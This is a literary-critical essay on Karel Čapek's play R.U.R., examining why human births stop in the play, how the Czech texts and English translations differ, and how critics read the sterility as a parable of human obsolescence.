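# Human sterility and obsolescence in Karel Čapek's R.U.R.

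## The play and the end of human births

*R.U.R.* is a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek (1890–1938) about a company, Rossum's Universal Robots, that makes artificial workers and sells them all over the world. The play introduced the word "robot", which Čapek's brother Josef suggested to him. The robots rebel and exterminate their makers. Before the rebellion reaches the stage, the characters learn that people everywhere have stopped having children, and one of them tries to do something about it.

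Čapek finished the play in April 1920 and the book appeared that November, according to Česká knižnice's *Karel Čapek*, a seminar text on his drama. Horáková (2006) recounts in *85 let Čapkových Robotů a jejich proměn* that an amateur company in Hradec Králové first performed the play on 2 January 1921, before the official premiere at the National Theatre in Prague on 25 January.

### Texts and translations

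The play exists in two Czech versions, the first edition of 1920 and a revision of 1921. The subtitle of Čapek's *RUR* (1920) lists an introductory comedy, which English critics usually call the Prologue, and three acts.

British and American audiences first saw a rather different play. Paul Selver translated it, the director Nigel Playfair adapted the translation for the stage, and productions in New York (October 1922) and London (April 1923) used versions of the result. Blackbird's *Variant Editions of R.U.R. in Translation* (2022) compares three English texts, all copyrighted 1923 and all different. The two American texts turn the original prologue and three acts into three acts and an epilogue, while the Oxford text has four acts. In *Prove You're Not a Robot*, a review of a recent edition, the critic Jonathan Bolton (2024) writes that the early English versions left out whole characters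 and primly avoided sex and violence, which makes them a poor guide to a motif that concerns reproduction. The early versions also shortened the final scene.

Full translations came much later. Claudia Novack-Jones's translation of the 1921 text appeared in 1990, and Bolton still recommends it as readable and accurate. David Wyllie's followed in 2006, and Štěpán Šimek's, from the 1920 edition, in 2024. Quotations from here on use Wyllie's translation (Čapek, *R.U.R.*, 1921). It is complete and easy to find, but it contains anachronisms (at one point Domin and Helena discuss the lack of a fax), so a single English word in it is not reliable enough to support an argument.

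### Workers without desire

The Prologue is mostly explanation. Helena Glory, the twenty-one-year-old daughter of an industrialist, arrives on the factory's island on behalf of the League of Humanity, a society that wants to free the robots. Harry Domin, the director general, tells her how the business began. A scientist named Rossum came to the island to study marine biology and discovered a substance that behaved like living tissue but had a different chemistry. He wanted to build a man out of it to prove that creation needed no God. He copied everything, including the appendix and the sexual organs, and after ten years of work he produced a creature that lived for three days.

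Rossum's nephew, whom Domin calls young Rossum, was an engineer at heart. He decided that the human body was far too complicated and began leaving things out. In Domin's words, he "threw out the man and put in the robot". He thought a worker did not need to play the violin or feel happy, so he designed one that could do neither.

The robots are still made of flesh. Machines in the factory mix tissue for a thousand robots at a time and spin nerves and veins like thread, and other robots assemble the parts. The best robots last about twenty years. They look so human that Helena mistakes Domin's typist, the robot Sulla, for a girl, and soon afterwards mistakes the factory's human managers for robots. Other people later portrayed robots as metal machines, which Čapek disliked. In a 1935 newspaper column, translated as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996), he protested that his own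 robots were not sheet metal and cogwheels. He had imagined a chemist discovering an organic matter in which life might have developed if it had taken another path.

Reproduction was among the things young Rossum left out of the robots. Domin observes with some embarrassment that if a factory makes people, there is "not really much need" for sexual organs. The company sells female robots only because customers expect a housemaid or a typist to be a woman, and Domin reports that male and female robots are "simply indifferent to each other". The Dublin Review of Books' *A Great Worker* (2021) notes that the robots lack both the organs for sexual reproduction and the emotions and desires that would lead to it. Fabry, the technical director, tells Helena that from a technical point of view "the whole of childhood is quite pointless". The managers have come to think of birth and growing up as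 a slow method of production, though at this stage nobody on the island has heard of any trouble with human births.

The Čapek brothers had tried out part of this idea in "The System", a short story they published in 1908 and collected in 1918. Horáková notes that critics often cite it as the original version of *R.U.R.* Its central figure, Ripraton, is a factory owner whose parents, also factory owners, were killed by striking workers. He concludes that his parents' system was not thorough enough. Kalnická's *Čapkové a metafora ženy (povídka „Systém“)* recounts how Ripraton picks out men who think nothing, know nothing and want nothing, then tries to reduce their interest in food and sex. He allows them women only occasionally and at night, so that they never see a woman's beauty. He considers woman the enemy of every system. But the workers come under women's influence by accident, begin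 to want happiness, destroy the factory and kill Ripraton's wife and children.

The resemblance to the play is plain enough, but it has a limit. Ripraton takes living men and tries to train desire out of them, while young Rossum starts from raw material and never puts it in. And in the story only the workers lose anything. Their employer has a family, and nothing suggests that births are falling in the world outside. The idea that sterility might spread from the artificial workers to the people who live off them belongs to *R.U.R.*

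### The week without a birth

By the end of the Prologue, Domin has bullied Helena into an engagement in under five minutes by his own watch. Act One takes place exactly ten years later, when the two are married and have no children. Helena's old nurse Nana, who is devout and loathes the robots, has joined her on the island. The same men still manage the company. Besides Domin and Fabry, the important ones here are Alquist, the elderly head of construction, who prefers laying bricks to running his department; Dr. Gall, who leads physiological research; and Busman, the commercial director. Gall has secretly been making a few hundred robots more like people because Helena begged him to. One of them, also called Helena, is a beautiful and useless robot made in her likeness. Critics can call the two Human Helena and Robot Helena to distinguish them.

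In the Prologue the managers promised Human Helena a world of plenty in which nobody would have to work. In the decade since, the robots have taken over the work, but workers rose against them and smashed them. People gave the robots weapons to defend themselves, and many of the workers died. Governments then bought robots as soldiers and used them in wars. Now no post has reached the island for a week. The men suspect a robot revolt, but they have covered her room with flowers and told her nothing, to spare her the worry.

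The human Helena sends Nana for the newspapers, and the latest is a week old. Nana sounds out headlines about war in the Balkans, robot soldiers massacring more than seven hundred thousand people, and a first robot union in Le Havre. When she reaches a long word in big letters, "procreation", she hands the paper to Helena, who reads, "Once again, not a single birth has been recorded during the seven days."

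The notice's first two words show that this is not the first such week. Čapek never gives the date of the last birth or any figures for the years before it. Human Helena finds the report odd, as if it were new to her, but the two men she then questions are not surprised. The notice reports that there were no births but does not explain why. When Human Helena tells Alquist that the whole world is "becoming sterile", she could mean either that people cannot have children or that they will not.

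Helena asks Alquist, and then Gall, why people have stopped having children. The two men give different answers, and neither agrees with Nana, who says God has punished mankind. A more practical part of the conversation with Gall seems to decide her. He tells her that calling for an end to robot production would be suicide, because robots make life so much easier that people would lynch anyone who did so. If production did stop, people would have to go back to where they had been, "unless it's already too late". She points to the flowers in her room, new varieties bred by Hallemeier, another of the managers, and asks whether they are sterile too. Gall says that of course they are, since nobody meant them to reproduce.

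### The burning of the manuscript

As soon as Gall has gone, Human Helena tells Nana to light a fire, though it is the middle of summer, and fetches an armful of old yellow paper. It is Rossum's manuscript, the only written record of how to make robots. She asks Nana what she would say if the papers were the biggest invention in the world. Nana replies that she would say to burn them, and Human Helena puts the sheets on the fire one after another.

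Within minutes the men come in to celebrate. A mail boat is on its way, so they believe the danger has passed, and they finally tell human Helena what it was. If the robots had attacked, the managers would have sailed off in a gunboat with the manuscript and waited for the robots to give in, since nobody could make more of them without it. Gall calls the manuscript "our trump card". Helena turns pale. The boat brings no post, only bundles of leaflets in which the robots' union calls on all robots to exterminate mankind. By noon robots have surrounded the house.

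In Act Two Busman proposes offering the robots the manuscript in return for safe passage for the thirty or so people on the island, since the robots will wear out in twenty years and cannot replace themselves. He means to hold part of it back, and is dismayed when his colleagues insist on honesty. Domin hesitates because the sale would put the robots beyond human control for good, but he goes to fetch the papers and finds them gone. Human Helena confesses that she has burned both copies. Gall and Hallemeier remember most of the process, but not how to make two of the substances on which the robots' life depends, and rediscovering them could take years.

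Domin asks Helena why she burned Rossum's manuscript. She says she wanted them all to leave the island and the factory to be gone, but the reason she keeps returning to is that if the company went on making robots, "no-one would have any children any more". Domin does not understand. Fabry tells her she was quite right, but he does not mention the lack of births. His reason is that the robots will now die out, and any people who survive somewhere will get the world back.

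Burning the manuscript took away the islanders' only chance of rescue, though it might not have saved them. The leaflets had ordered the robots to spare nobody, so Busman's bargain might have failed even with the manuscript in his hand. He does go out to them, with half a billion in cash and cheques, and dies on the electrified garden fence before anyone can tell whether they would have dealt with him. In Act Three, after the robots have tried to run the factory themselves and produced only lumps of bloody meat, they offer to pay Alquist anything he asks for the formula. The manuscript was therefore worth a great deal to them, but they might not have realized this during the siege.

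The robots storm the house and kill everyone except Alquist. Their leader, Radius, spares him because he "works with his hands like a robot". In Act Three Alquist, now the last human being, fails to recover the formula, and the robots face extinction too. Then Robot Helena and a robot named Primus fall in love, each offers to die in the other's place, and Alquist sends them into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

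### Two ends for humanity

Čapek therefore writes two separate ends for the human race into one plot: a visible revolt and a halt in births that is already under way when Act One begins. If no woman anywhere gives birth, the species will die out within a lifetime, without any violence. On the morning of the siege, Domin asks for just "another hundred years of mankind" in which to bring forth a higher kind of man, but at the birth rate the newspaper reports, humanity would have died out before those hundred years were over.

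Reviewers have noticed the doubling but say little about it. In a note to its reprint of the play, Blackbird (2022) calls the sterility a parallel plot point. The Dublin Review of Books describes two "different but related problems", one from the robots' condition and the other from reproduction, and says the play's humans seem "unwilling or unable" to have children. Bolton writes that they stop having children "for unknown reasons, but somehow appropriately".

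The end of human births and the robot revolt run almost parallel in the play. When the besieged managers argue in Act Two over what caused the revolt, they blame the governments that turned robots into soldiers, Gall's alterations, and the number of robots sold. None of them mentions the births. The two plots meet only when the human Helena burns the manuscript in her fireplace. She burns it because births have stopped, which deprives the people on the island of their only bargaining chip and the robots of their only means of making more robots. No one lives long enough to learn whether burning it would also have restored human births.

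## Why the births stop, according to the characters

On the morning of the siege, the human Helena hears three explanations of why births have stopped, from her nurse Nana, Alquist the builder and Dr. Gall the physiologist. Her husband Domin offers none, but all three explanations concern the world he set out to make, and they are easier to follow once his case for it is clear.

### Domin's promise

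In the Prologue, Busman says that a robot costs three quarters of a cent an hour, food included. Bread has fallen to two cents a loaf, and he expects it to cost a tenth of a cent in five years. Alquist remarks that all the workers in the world will be out of a job, and Domin agrees. Domin says that in ten years the robots will make so much of everything that nothing will have a price and nobody will be poor. With no work left to do, people will do only what they want to do (only what they love, in Čapek's Czech) and will live to perfect themselves. He admits that some terrible things may happen first.

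Domin sells robots, but he also cares about what work does to people forced to do it. He tells an imaginary labourer that he will no longer have to dig coal, mind somebody else's machines or lose his soul in a job he hates. He says that Adam had to earn his bread by the sweat of his brow, but that man can now return to the paradise where God fed him by hand.

Alquist thinks this sounds too much like Paradise. He asks whether there wasn't "something good about serving others, something great about humility", and some dignity in working and getting tired. The Czech word translated as "dignity" is *ctnost*, virtue, which suits him better because he thinks work and tiredness are good for a person's character, while dignity might mean only that other people respect a worker. Domin concedes that there may have been something in it, but says nobody can reckon with such losses while remaking the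 world.

On the last day, in Act Two, with the robots at the garden fence, Alquist says that the crime was making them in the first place. Domin is still not sorry. He says that ending the slavery of labour "was not a bad dream". Alquist answers that nobody else ever dreamed it, because old Rossum cared about his godless experiments, young Rossum about his millions and the shareholders about their dividends. Domin thumps the table and says he would not have given an hour of his time for dividends. He hated poverty and humiliation, and he wanted to turn all mankind into an aristocracy. Alquist may well be right about the company's motives, but that does not make the dream a bad one.

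### Nana: a punishment

Nana expects God to punish people for making robots even before she learns that births have stopped. While fastening Human Helena's dress, she grumbles that the robots have no young, though even a dog has young. She says that making them dishonours the image of God and will bring a terrible punishment. A few minutes later Helena reads out the newspaper notice about the births, and Nana decides that this is the punishment. She says God has punished people "by making all the women infertile" because, out of the pride of Satan, they tried to create as He does. He once threw them out of Paradise, she says, and now He is throwing them out of the whole world.

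In Nana's account, the punishment fits the offence, since God has made people unable to have children after they began manufacturing people. She is the only one of the three who states plainly what has happened to the human body. In the Czech, which is as definite as the English, she says the Lord has wounded the women with *neplodnost*, barrenness. She includes her mistress, telling Human Helena that God knows perfectly well why He gave her no children.

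Nana's explanation that the births have stopped as a punishment from God carries little weight, because she explains everything this way. She has just said the same of the war in the Balkans, and she would probably say it of a flood.

### Alquist: a paradise that is a curse

Alquist has worked as a bricklayer for years because he is worried. Progress makes him dizzy in a way that heights do not, and he finds it "more decent" to lay one brick than to draw up plans that are too big. Since Nana's prayers include none against progress, he has made up his own. He thanks God for tiredness and asks Him to show Domin and the others their error, destroy their works, and help people "return to work and anxiety". He seems to mean that people with nothing to worry about have nothing to look after either. He is not sure that he believes in God, but he finds praying better than thinking too much.

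When the human Helena asks Alquist why women have stopped having children, he first replies, "You think I know?" He then says that nobody needs children because people have entered paradise. They no longer have to feel pain or do anything except enjoy themselves, and they stuff food into their mouths without standing up. Robots take care of work, children and the poor. Alquist calls the world "one bestial orgy" and Domin's Sodom. He says that nobody needs men any more and that women are not going to give them children.

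Alquist is angry and runs several causes together, but he makes a serious argument. He mentions children between work and the poor, as one more thing that people used to have to look after. Robots took over all these duties at once. People who never have to do anything tiresome for anybody may lose the habit, and a small child means years of tiresome work. The name Sodom fits such a place even apart from the orgy, because Ezekiel lists the city's sins as pride, plenty of bread, idleness and neglect of the poor.

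Domin promised to abolish hunger and toil, and Alquist says that nobody is born because both are gone. If Alquist is right, the success of Domin's plan stopped the births.

It may not have worked. The newspaper that reports no births also reports war and massacre, and the victims were not living without pain. The managers, whom Alquist knows best, do not live as he describes either. They talk about production all day. In Act Two Hallemeier, with perhaps an hour to live, asks his friends what they ever enjoyed and decides that he should have taken up pleasure much earlier. These hard-working men have no children either. Alquist lives on the same island, so his account of the worldwide orgy presumably comes from newspapers or his imagination.

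### Gall: too many workers

Gall first says that scientists do not understand why the births have stopped. When the human Helena presses him, he says it is because robots are being made, because there is "an excess of manpower", and because mankind is no longer needed. He hesitates, then says it is as if making robots were an offence against nature, and that nothing can be done against the force of nature.

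The head of physiological research does not mention examining any man or woman who has failed to have a child, even though he examined the robot Radius a few minutes earlier. Radius had been smashing things, so he tested the robot's pupils, stuck a needle in his hand, and concluded that this was no ordinary robot fault.

Gall's economic reason is also incomplete. A surplus of labour explains why an employer or a government might want fewer children, but not why parents would have fewer, especially when bread at two cents a loaf makes a child cheaper to feed than ever. Perhaps people who feel unneeded lose the will to have families, which would bring Gall close to Alquist. Or perhaps nature somehow responds to the surplus, which is Nana's explanation with nature in place of God. Gall leans towards the second explanation, but qualifies it with "as if".

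### The speech in Czech and in English

Česká knižnice quotes the central part of Alquist's speech in Czech, where he says that nothing is more terrible than giving people paradise on earth. He asks "Proč ženy přestaly rodit?" (why have women stopped giving birth?) and answers that the whole world has become Domin's Sodom. Wyllie's full translation keeps the question and answer but renders "paradise on earth" as "Heaven on Earth". This slightly hides the echo of the Prologue, where Alquist used the same Czech word, *ráj*, for Domin's plans.

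Wyllie's wording matters more a little earlier, when Human Helena has just read the notice. In his translation she says that "people have stopped having children", which sounds like something parents have done and might have chosen. Her Czech line, *lidé se přestávají rodit* ("people are ceasing to be born"), doesn't mention parents. Alquist makes women the subject of the verb in his question, but he says only that they have stopped having children. His line that women "aren't going to" give men children could just as easily be a forecast as a refusal, so the case for a deliberate birth strike should not rest on it.

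The early English version, published in the Samuel French acting edition of the Selver–Playfair version, Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), omits the speech. Alquist instead says that he sees the destruction of mankind coming and that it is bound to happen "unless—unless". He does not mention sterility, Sodom, or what women will or will not do for men. His prayer is also milder. He thanks God for toil rather than for tiredness, and he wants people to return to their labours but not to their anxiety. Nana still calls the lack of births a punishment, but in that scene she no longer says that God is punishing people or that the women are infertile. If the adapters were bowdlerizing, as Blackbird's *R.U.R. Introduction* (2022) suggests, a speech about a bestial orgy would have been an obvious cut.

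Gall, on the other hand, says more in this edition. People are "becoming superfluous", and he finds it awful that man should die out after only thirty years of competition. He says the universities are petitioning to limit robot production, because otherwise mankind will become extinct "through lack of fertility". But the company's shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers are frantically ordering robots. Gall says none of this in Wyllie's translation, which follows the 1921 text. The lines could come from the first Czech edition, so they are not necessarily an English invention.

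Anyone who read or saw the acting edition would therefore have come away with a different explanation. It omits Alquist's moral cause and barely mentions Nana's religious one. It mostly leaves Gall's explanation, that robots have outcompeted people and that the businesses and governments profiting from robots will not stop. Gall's phrase about fertility also suggests that people cannot have children, whereas the missing speech suggested that they no longer cared to.

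### Unable or unwilling

The best evidence that people cannot have children is the newspaper's figure of zero births. Laziness or despair might greatly lower the birth rate, but it is hard to see how they could bring it to zero across the world. Some women would become pregnant without meaning to, and others would have children on principle. Nana, whom Human Helena calls "the voice of the people", cannot be the only devout person who loathes the robots and thinks it natural for every creature to have young. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to doubt the figure. The Czech notice says that no births were *reported*, and a world full of wars and massacres might not be reporting them all.

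The human Helena also doesn't fit the idea that women refuse to have children. She plainly wants them. She asks her mirror why God gave her none, and when she begs Domin to leave the island, she imagines a place where everyone can marry and have children. She is certainly not withholding a child from a man she finds superfluous, though her case proves little about the rest of the world, since plenty of couples were childless before there were robots.

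The characters' behaviour, however, suggests that people have lost the will to have children rather than the ability. Nobody mentions a disease, a poison or a failed pregnancy, and the men keep making plans that depend on people being able to have children. In Act Two Fabry looks forward to a little farm on an island where the human race would start again. After the manuscript has gone, he says even a few surviving savages could catch up in a thousand years, though Gall had suggested only that morning that it might be too late. In Act Three Alquist orders the robots to find men and women, since only people can procreate. All this might be desperate hope, or the men might have forgotten about the births under siege, but it makes more sense if a hard life on a farm could bring back the will to have children.

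Gall says that people would lynch anyone who called for an end to robot production. They can hardly be unaware of the lack of births, which the newspapers are printing in large type, yet they would still kill to keep their robots. They are choosing comfort, but it does not follow that they have chosen to be childless. A man might want both a robot and a family, and either not believe that the first prevents the second or hope that somebody else will give up their robots. Gall himself is not certain that the robots are connected to the lack of births.

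This makes people partly responsible even if Nana is right and their bodies have failed them, because they are refusing the only remedy anyone has thought of. It also means extinction can happen without anyone deciding on it. Busman says of the revolt that every greedy little order for robots added its pebble to the avalanche. He could have said the same of the end of births, because each buyer gets cheap labour immediately while the harm falls on the whole species.

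Nothing that happens in the play shows whether people have become unable to have children or have lost the will to. The number of births reported in the newspaper fits inability better, but most of what the characters say and do fits a loss of will. Čapek's 1922 comment that everyone in the play is right does not help much, because God's anger and women's indifference are different causes and would need different cures.

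### Human Helena's inference

The human Helena combines the three explanations. She tells Domin that everyone said people "can't have children because there were so many robots", but only Gall talked about a surplus. Nana blamed pride, and Alquist blamed paradise and never said that people could not have children. Still, Helena has noticed that in all three explanations the births would not have stopped without the robots. She has also heard Alquist pray for God to destroy the works of Domin and his friends, and later that morning she burns Rossum's manuscript.

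Burning the manuscript is a reasonable bet for someone who cannot tell which explanation is true, but it may not have worked. Millions of robots would still be at work. If Gall is right about the surplus, it would shrink slowly over the robots' twenty-year lifespan, and a woman of twenty-one would be forty-one before the last of them wore out. If Alquist is right, people would have to take up work and worry again and come to want children in the process. If Nana is right, God would have to forgive people, and the loss of the instructions for making robots might not be enough for that.

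Just before Helena fetches the papers, she repeats to herself Gall's warning that it might be too late to go back, says "No!" and thinks no more about it. But removing a cause does not always undo its effects. If Hallemeier stopped breeding new flowers, his sterile ones would still not set seed.

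## The sterility as a parable of human obsolescence

None of the three explanations that Human Helena hears explains the sterility well in terms of people's bodies or wishes. A parable does not need such an explanation. Read as a parable, the sterility means that people die out because nothing needs them any more, and Čapek turned that idea into a literal event that a newspaper could report. Gall and Alquist give this reading some support when they say that nobody needs people now, but neither explains how being unneeded would stop births.

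Writers had worried about human uselessness for decades before *R.U.R.* *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces this worry to the English author Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler feared that machines would make strong and weak people equal, so that natural selection would no longer keep the human body fit. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground, where a machine meets all their physical needs, and their bodies have degenerated.

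Čapek's people show no such decline. Nobody in the play calls them feeble, and births stop sometime in the ten years between the Prologue and Act One, far too quickly for evolution to be the cause. Butler feared that machines would become parasites on people, but Čapek's robots declare in their leaflet that man is a parasite on them.

### Čapek and his first critics

The 1923 London production led to a public dispute between the playwright George Bernard Shaw and the essayist G. K. Chesterton. According to *Robots, Extinction, and Salvation* (Odorčák and Bakošová, 2021), both men took the play as a warning, but Chesterton thought it warned against alienation and Shaw against passivity.

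These are different complaints. An alienated worker works for somebody else's purposes and without satisfaction, like the coal miner Domin imagines in the Prologue, while a passive person leaves the work to others. Shaw's warning leads more directly to the sterility, because the miners and factory hands of the old world had children, and the births stop only after robots take their jobs. The story of how Čapek got his idea better supports Chesterton's. As Odorčák and Bakošová retell it, he was riding a suburban tram so full of workers that some stood on the steps, and their patience astonished him.

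Čapek replied to the London critics in "The Meaning of R.U.R.", an article in the *Saturday Review*. He felt they had paid too much attention to one of his devices, and wrote that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

That complaint came from Čapek as a playwright defending his human characters, and it suits a reading centred on what happens to people.

Čapek's other comments fit this reading less well. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, quotes him as saying that the product of the human brain "has escaped the control of human hands", which he called the comedy of science. He described old Rossum as a typical scientific materialist of the nineteenth century and young Rossum as a modern scientist who wants "not to prove, but to manufacture". People can lose control of a machine that still depends heavily on them, so losing control is different from becoming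 obsolete.

Odorčák and Bakošová note that Čapek also called Alquist a Tolstoyan. Leo Tolstoy preached manual labour and a simple Christianity, and Čapek thought him old-fashioned but admired his grasp of human sympathy. The label therefore suggests some fondness for Alquist's views, but not agreement, since Čapek also held that everyone in the play is right.

Better evidence that Čapek connected work with being human comes from a book review. In May 1920, six months before *R.U.R.* was published, he reviewed Jindřich Fleischner's *Chrám práce* ("The Cathedral of Work"), which praises creative labour as one of the things that make people human. Bolton, who points out the review, thinks the book left many traces in the play and takes the review as a sign that machines and unfree labour were on Čapek's mind while he was writing.

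### Freedom from work

Nicholas Anderson's article *'Only We Have Perished'* (2014) is the most compact modern version of the obsolescence reading. Its abstract, reprinted in a South Florida State College library guide, starts from Domin's belief that robot labour will free people from necessity and let them realize themselves without conditions. Anderson argues that this attempt at autonomy ends in "an autoimmune disorder, in which human life extinguishes itself". In an autoimmune disease, the body's defences attack its own tissue. Likewise, the robots Domin builds to protect human freedom destroy the people who were supposed to enjoy it.

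The comparison with a disease fits the sterility better than it fits the revolt. Robots with guns are a visible enemy, even if people made and armed them, whereas the sterility has no attacker. But the comparison doesn't explain what causes the sterility. To explain how freedom leads to it, Anderson's reader has to add that people need some necessity in their lives, and that without it they stop doing even what nobody forces them to do.

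Hegel's account of master and bondsman is one way to describe what happens to people who only give orders. Two people fight for recognition, and the one who fears death submits and works for the other. Over time, the master comes to depend on the bondsman's labour, while the bondsman becomes independent by shaping things with his own hands. In *The Phenomenology of Robots*, Kinyon (1999) applies this account to Radius, the robot who smashes statues in the library and tells Human Helena that he will not work for her. Radius describes the later stage when he says, in Kinyon's translation, "Robots make everything. You just command."

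Kinyon explains how masters become dispensable but does not discuss human births, so she does not explain why dispensable people would stop having children. There is historical reason to doubt that they would, since Domin wanted to make all mankind an aristocracy, and real aristocrats lived off other people's labour for centuries and still cared greatly about having heirs. A defender of the parable could answer that aristocrats had land and titles to pass on, whereas Domin promised a world where everything would be free and an inheritance would be worthless.

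Act Three contains stronger support. When Alquist tells the robots that they are only machines, one of them replies that terror and pain have turned them into souls. They now hear the voices of the people they killed, whom they call their fathers, and they long for successors. If Alquist was right that people stopped having children once they no longer had to suffer, then the robots reverse that change by learning to suffer and beginning to want a next generation. They also have a plainer motive, since they know they are wearing out.

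### Whom the robots spare

The robots judge people by their work. In their leaflet, they call man a parasite and say that robots are stronger and more intelligent. Radius spares only Alquist, who kept laying bricks when he had no need to, because he works with his hands. Radius tells him that he will build houses for robots and serve them.

The managers themselves set productivity as the standard of worth. Jordan observes that the play's humans judge by this standard, and that the robots win because each does the work of two and a half men. Jordan adds that people become more like machines and so lose the ability to reproduce. But this blurs the difference between the robots, which are infertile because young Rossum designed them to work, and the people around them, who became infertile after giving up work.

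Radius is also wrong about who is useful. Within a year the robots badly need a human being to recover the formula for making robots, rather than to build houses, because no robot can recover it. If people had become obsolete, killing them would not have harmed the robots. Kinyon finds a related mistake in Radius's ambition to be master of people, since a master needs someone alive to recognize him and Radius has ordered a massacre.

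The robots' own economy is perhaps the play's clearest picture of uselessness. They tell Alquist that they have mined and manufactured more than they can store. He asks whom it is for. They had meant it for future generations, but they cannot reproduce. The robots are still perfect workers, but the people who used their goods are dead, and the robots' work is as pointless as the idleness that Alquist condemned in people.

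### Profit, war and demand

Some critics blame the business of selling robots rather than the leisure robots make possible. An article on the website of the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that Čapek was attacking capitalist greed, not technology, because overproduction brings on the crisis. It cites Busman's explanation of the revolt, "Sheer volume!" (trans. Peter Majer and Cathy Porter), and the warning that dividends will ruin humanity. Drozenová (2020), in *Technika, autonomie a etika*, likewise reads the play as a social dystopia in which the dream of freeing people from work easily turns into its opposite.

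Much in the text supports this reading. Governments buy robots as soldiers, and the shareholders want more production. Gall's complaint about manufacturers also supports it. Wyllie's translation lacks the complaint, but Bolton quotes a matching line from Šimek's translation of the 1920 text, where Gall says every industrialist "keeps ordering Robots as if there was no tomorrow". Čapek therefore wrote at least that part of the complaint himself.

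The play also gives some reason to doubt that Domin's age of plenty ever arrived. He predicted that within ten years nothing would have a price, but ten years later the company still pays dividends, and Busman thinks money might buy the islanders their lives. If goods still had prices but people had no jobs, many might have been poor rather than pampered. Alquist's speech about universal pleasure would then describe only the rich, and people might be avoiding parenthood because they could not afford it. However, robots have made food extremely cheap, and Alquist says that they look after the poor.

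Busman himself blames demand rather than greed at the top. He tells Domin that a director does not control production and that the whole world wanted its robots. On this view, the customers are as much to blame as the shareholders. His account explains very well why nobody stopped the factory, even when people could see where it was leading, but it does not explain why people stopped having children. Investors, arms dealers and price competition all existed in 1920, when people were still having them. The play adds robots to that world, so the economic reading needs a further claim about what happens to people whose work a robot takes over. Alquist supplies one, so the two readings fit together better than their holders suggest.

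### Birth rates outside the play

The MIT Press volume that contains Šimek's translation also includes twenty essays, most of them by scientists, and two address this theme directly. The evolutionary biologist Julie Nováková writes about a future in which automation has left people jobless. Her title, "It Wasn't Wrong to Dream", recalls Domin's defence of himself on the last day, and in her subtitle she asks whether such a future would be paradise or hell. The roboticist Hemma Philamore considers the spread of humanoid robots alongside falling human birth rates. According to *Go to Hell, Robots!*, a review of the volume in Issues in Science and Technology, she wonders whether we might "automate away the human need to reproduce". The review's examples are sex robots, which might seem less trouble than a human partner, including one built to comply and another built to simulate resistance.

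Philamore writes about robots that replace lovers, but the robots in Čapek's play replace workers, and no character blames the lack of births on people preferring robots as sexual partners. The play can therefore illustrate Philamore's worry, but it cannot support the mechanism she has in mind.

Real birth rates also fit the parable poorly. They have fallen in many countries over several decades, while most adults kept working and hardly anyone owned a humanoid robot, so something other than robots must have caused most of the fall. No country has come near the figure in Human Helena's newspaper, either. Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek’s robots took on a life of their own* describes the play's global birth rate as "in free fall", which makes it sound like modern demographic news, but by Act One the rate has already reached zero. A low birth rate leaves time for people to change their minds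 or their policies, but Čapek's people have no children growing up who could do so.

### A new Adam and Eve

By the last act the robots face extinction, like the people they replaced, and their strength and usefulness cannot save them. Taylor and Dorin compare Rossum's manuscript to the robots' DNA, because the factory used its instructions to reproduce them collectively. When Human Helena burned it, she made the whole species infertile.

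Bolton notes that Primus and Robot Helena, the two robots who may escape this fate, laugh, dream, get bored and do not want to work. Engelsberg Ideas recalls the home that Robot Helena imagines for them, a cottage with a garden and two dogs. This makes it hard to argue that Čapek saw labour as the cure for sterility. Alquist prayed for people to return to work, but he finds hope in this couple because each offers to die in the other's place, which has nothing to do with work.

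It is unclear whether Primus and Robot Helena can have children. Engelsberg Ideas describes them as realizing that they can reproduce because they have fallen in love, but no child appears in Čapek's text. Young Rossum left out the organs they would need, and nobody says that Gall put them back. Alquist simply believes that life will begin again from love. Their situation seems to reverse the human sterility, since people had the organs but stopped having children. Odorčák's *Robot Babies* treats love and reproduction together as one of the play's main themes.

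Odorčák and Bakošová make the fullest case that the ending offers real hope. They begin with Čapek's 1920 essay on Henri Bergson, the French philosopher who explained evolution by a vital impulse running through all living things. Čapek objected that if individual creatures are only branches of one stream, each competing for its share, then egoism becomes the essence of life, which asceticism, generosity and fellowship show to be false. Egoism also can't achieve its own aim, since even the most selfish creature dies, whereas someone who lives for others has a share in something that continues. Primus and Robot Helena show the same selflessness, so if that is what matters most about being human, it survives in them after humans die out.

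This leaves two ways to understand Alquist's relief. He may think that the robots will preserve the best part of humanity, as children preserve something of their parents. Or he may have accepted that humanity was never exceptional and that its turn has ended. In either case, Odorčák and Bakošová can point to Čapek's remark that even an extreme pessimist would look back on the extinct species and say "it was a great thing, to be human". Hallemeier says much the same during the siege.

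They also raise the obvious objection that Alquist will still die, everyone he knew is dead, and it is hard to see how the survival of two robots helps any of them. Human parents can take comfort in children whom they raised and whose lives they wanted to go well. The dead of *R.U.R.* had no such hopes for the robots, who killed them. The survival of altruism might make the universe better, but that benefits whoever lives in it. Odorčák and Bakošová concede that altruism may be neither as effective nor as essential as Čapek hoped.

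Kinyon finds less hope in the speech. Alquist reads from Genesis, where God tells the first man and woman to be fruitful, to subdue the earth and to rule over every living thing. He has just admired two robots for their humility, but he sends them off with a command to dominate. Radius also wanted to rule, and the Czech words for his wish and for God's command share a root. Kinyon suspects that the next cycle of history may be as violent as the last. Čapek may have written a hopeful ending partly because he needed one. Kinyon quotes a letter in which he told his future wife, Olga, that he had been unwell and had searched "almost *křečovitě*" (convulsively) for a resolution in love. The word echoes the play's name for the fits in which robots drop their work and grind their teeth.

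Alquist's speech does not console people about their own fate, however. He says that the new life will have no use for anything people built, including their cities, factories, art and ideas, and that only we have perished. Anderson took his title from that line. People were already unnecessary as workers during the siege, and their obsolescence now extends to everything they ever made. Alquist is glad, because life will go on without it.

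Most early English-speaking audiences never heard this. Kinyon notes that Selver's translation lacks the last monologue and ends when Alquist says "Go. Adam—Eve." Without the speech, the scene is mainly a love story with a biblical joke at the end. The Theatre Guild opened its production at the Garrick Theatre in New York on 9 October 1922, and Blackbird's *Producer's Note* (2022) records an enthusiastic welcome. The magazine *Catholic World*, however, called the final scene an "insipid icing to an otherwise spicy cake". Its critic had probably not heard Alquist say that the new world would have no use for anything people had made.

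## Women, motherhood and the manufacture of life

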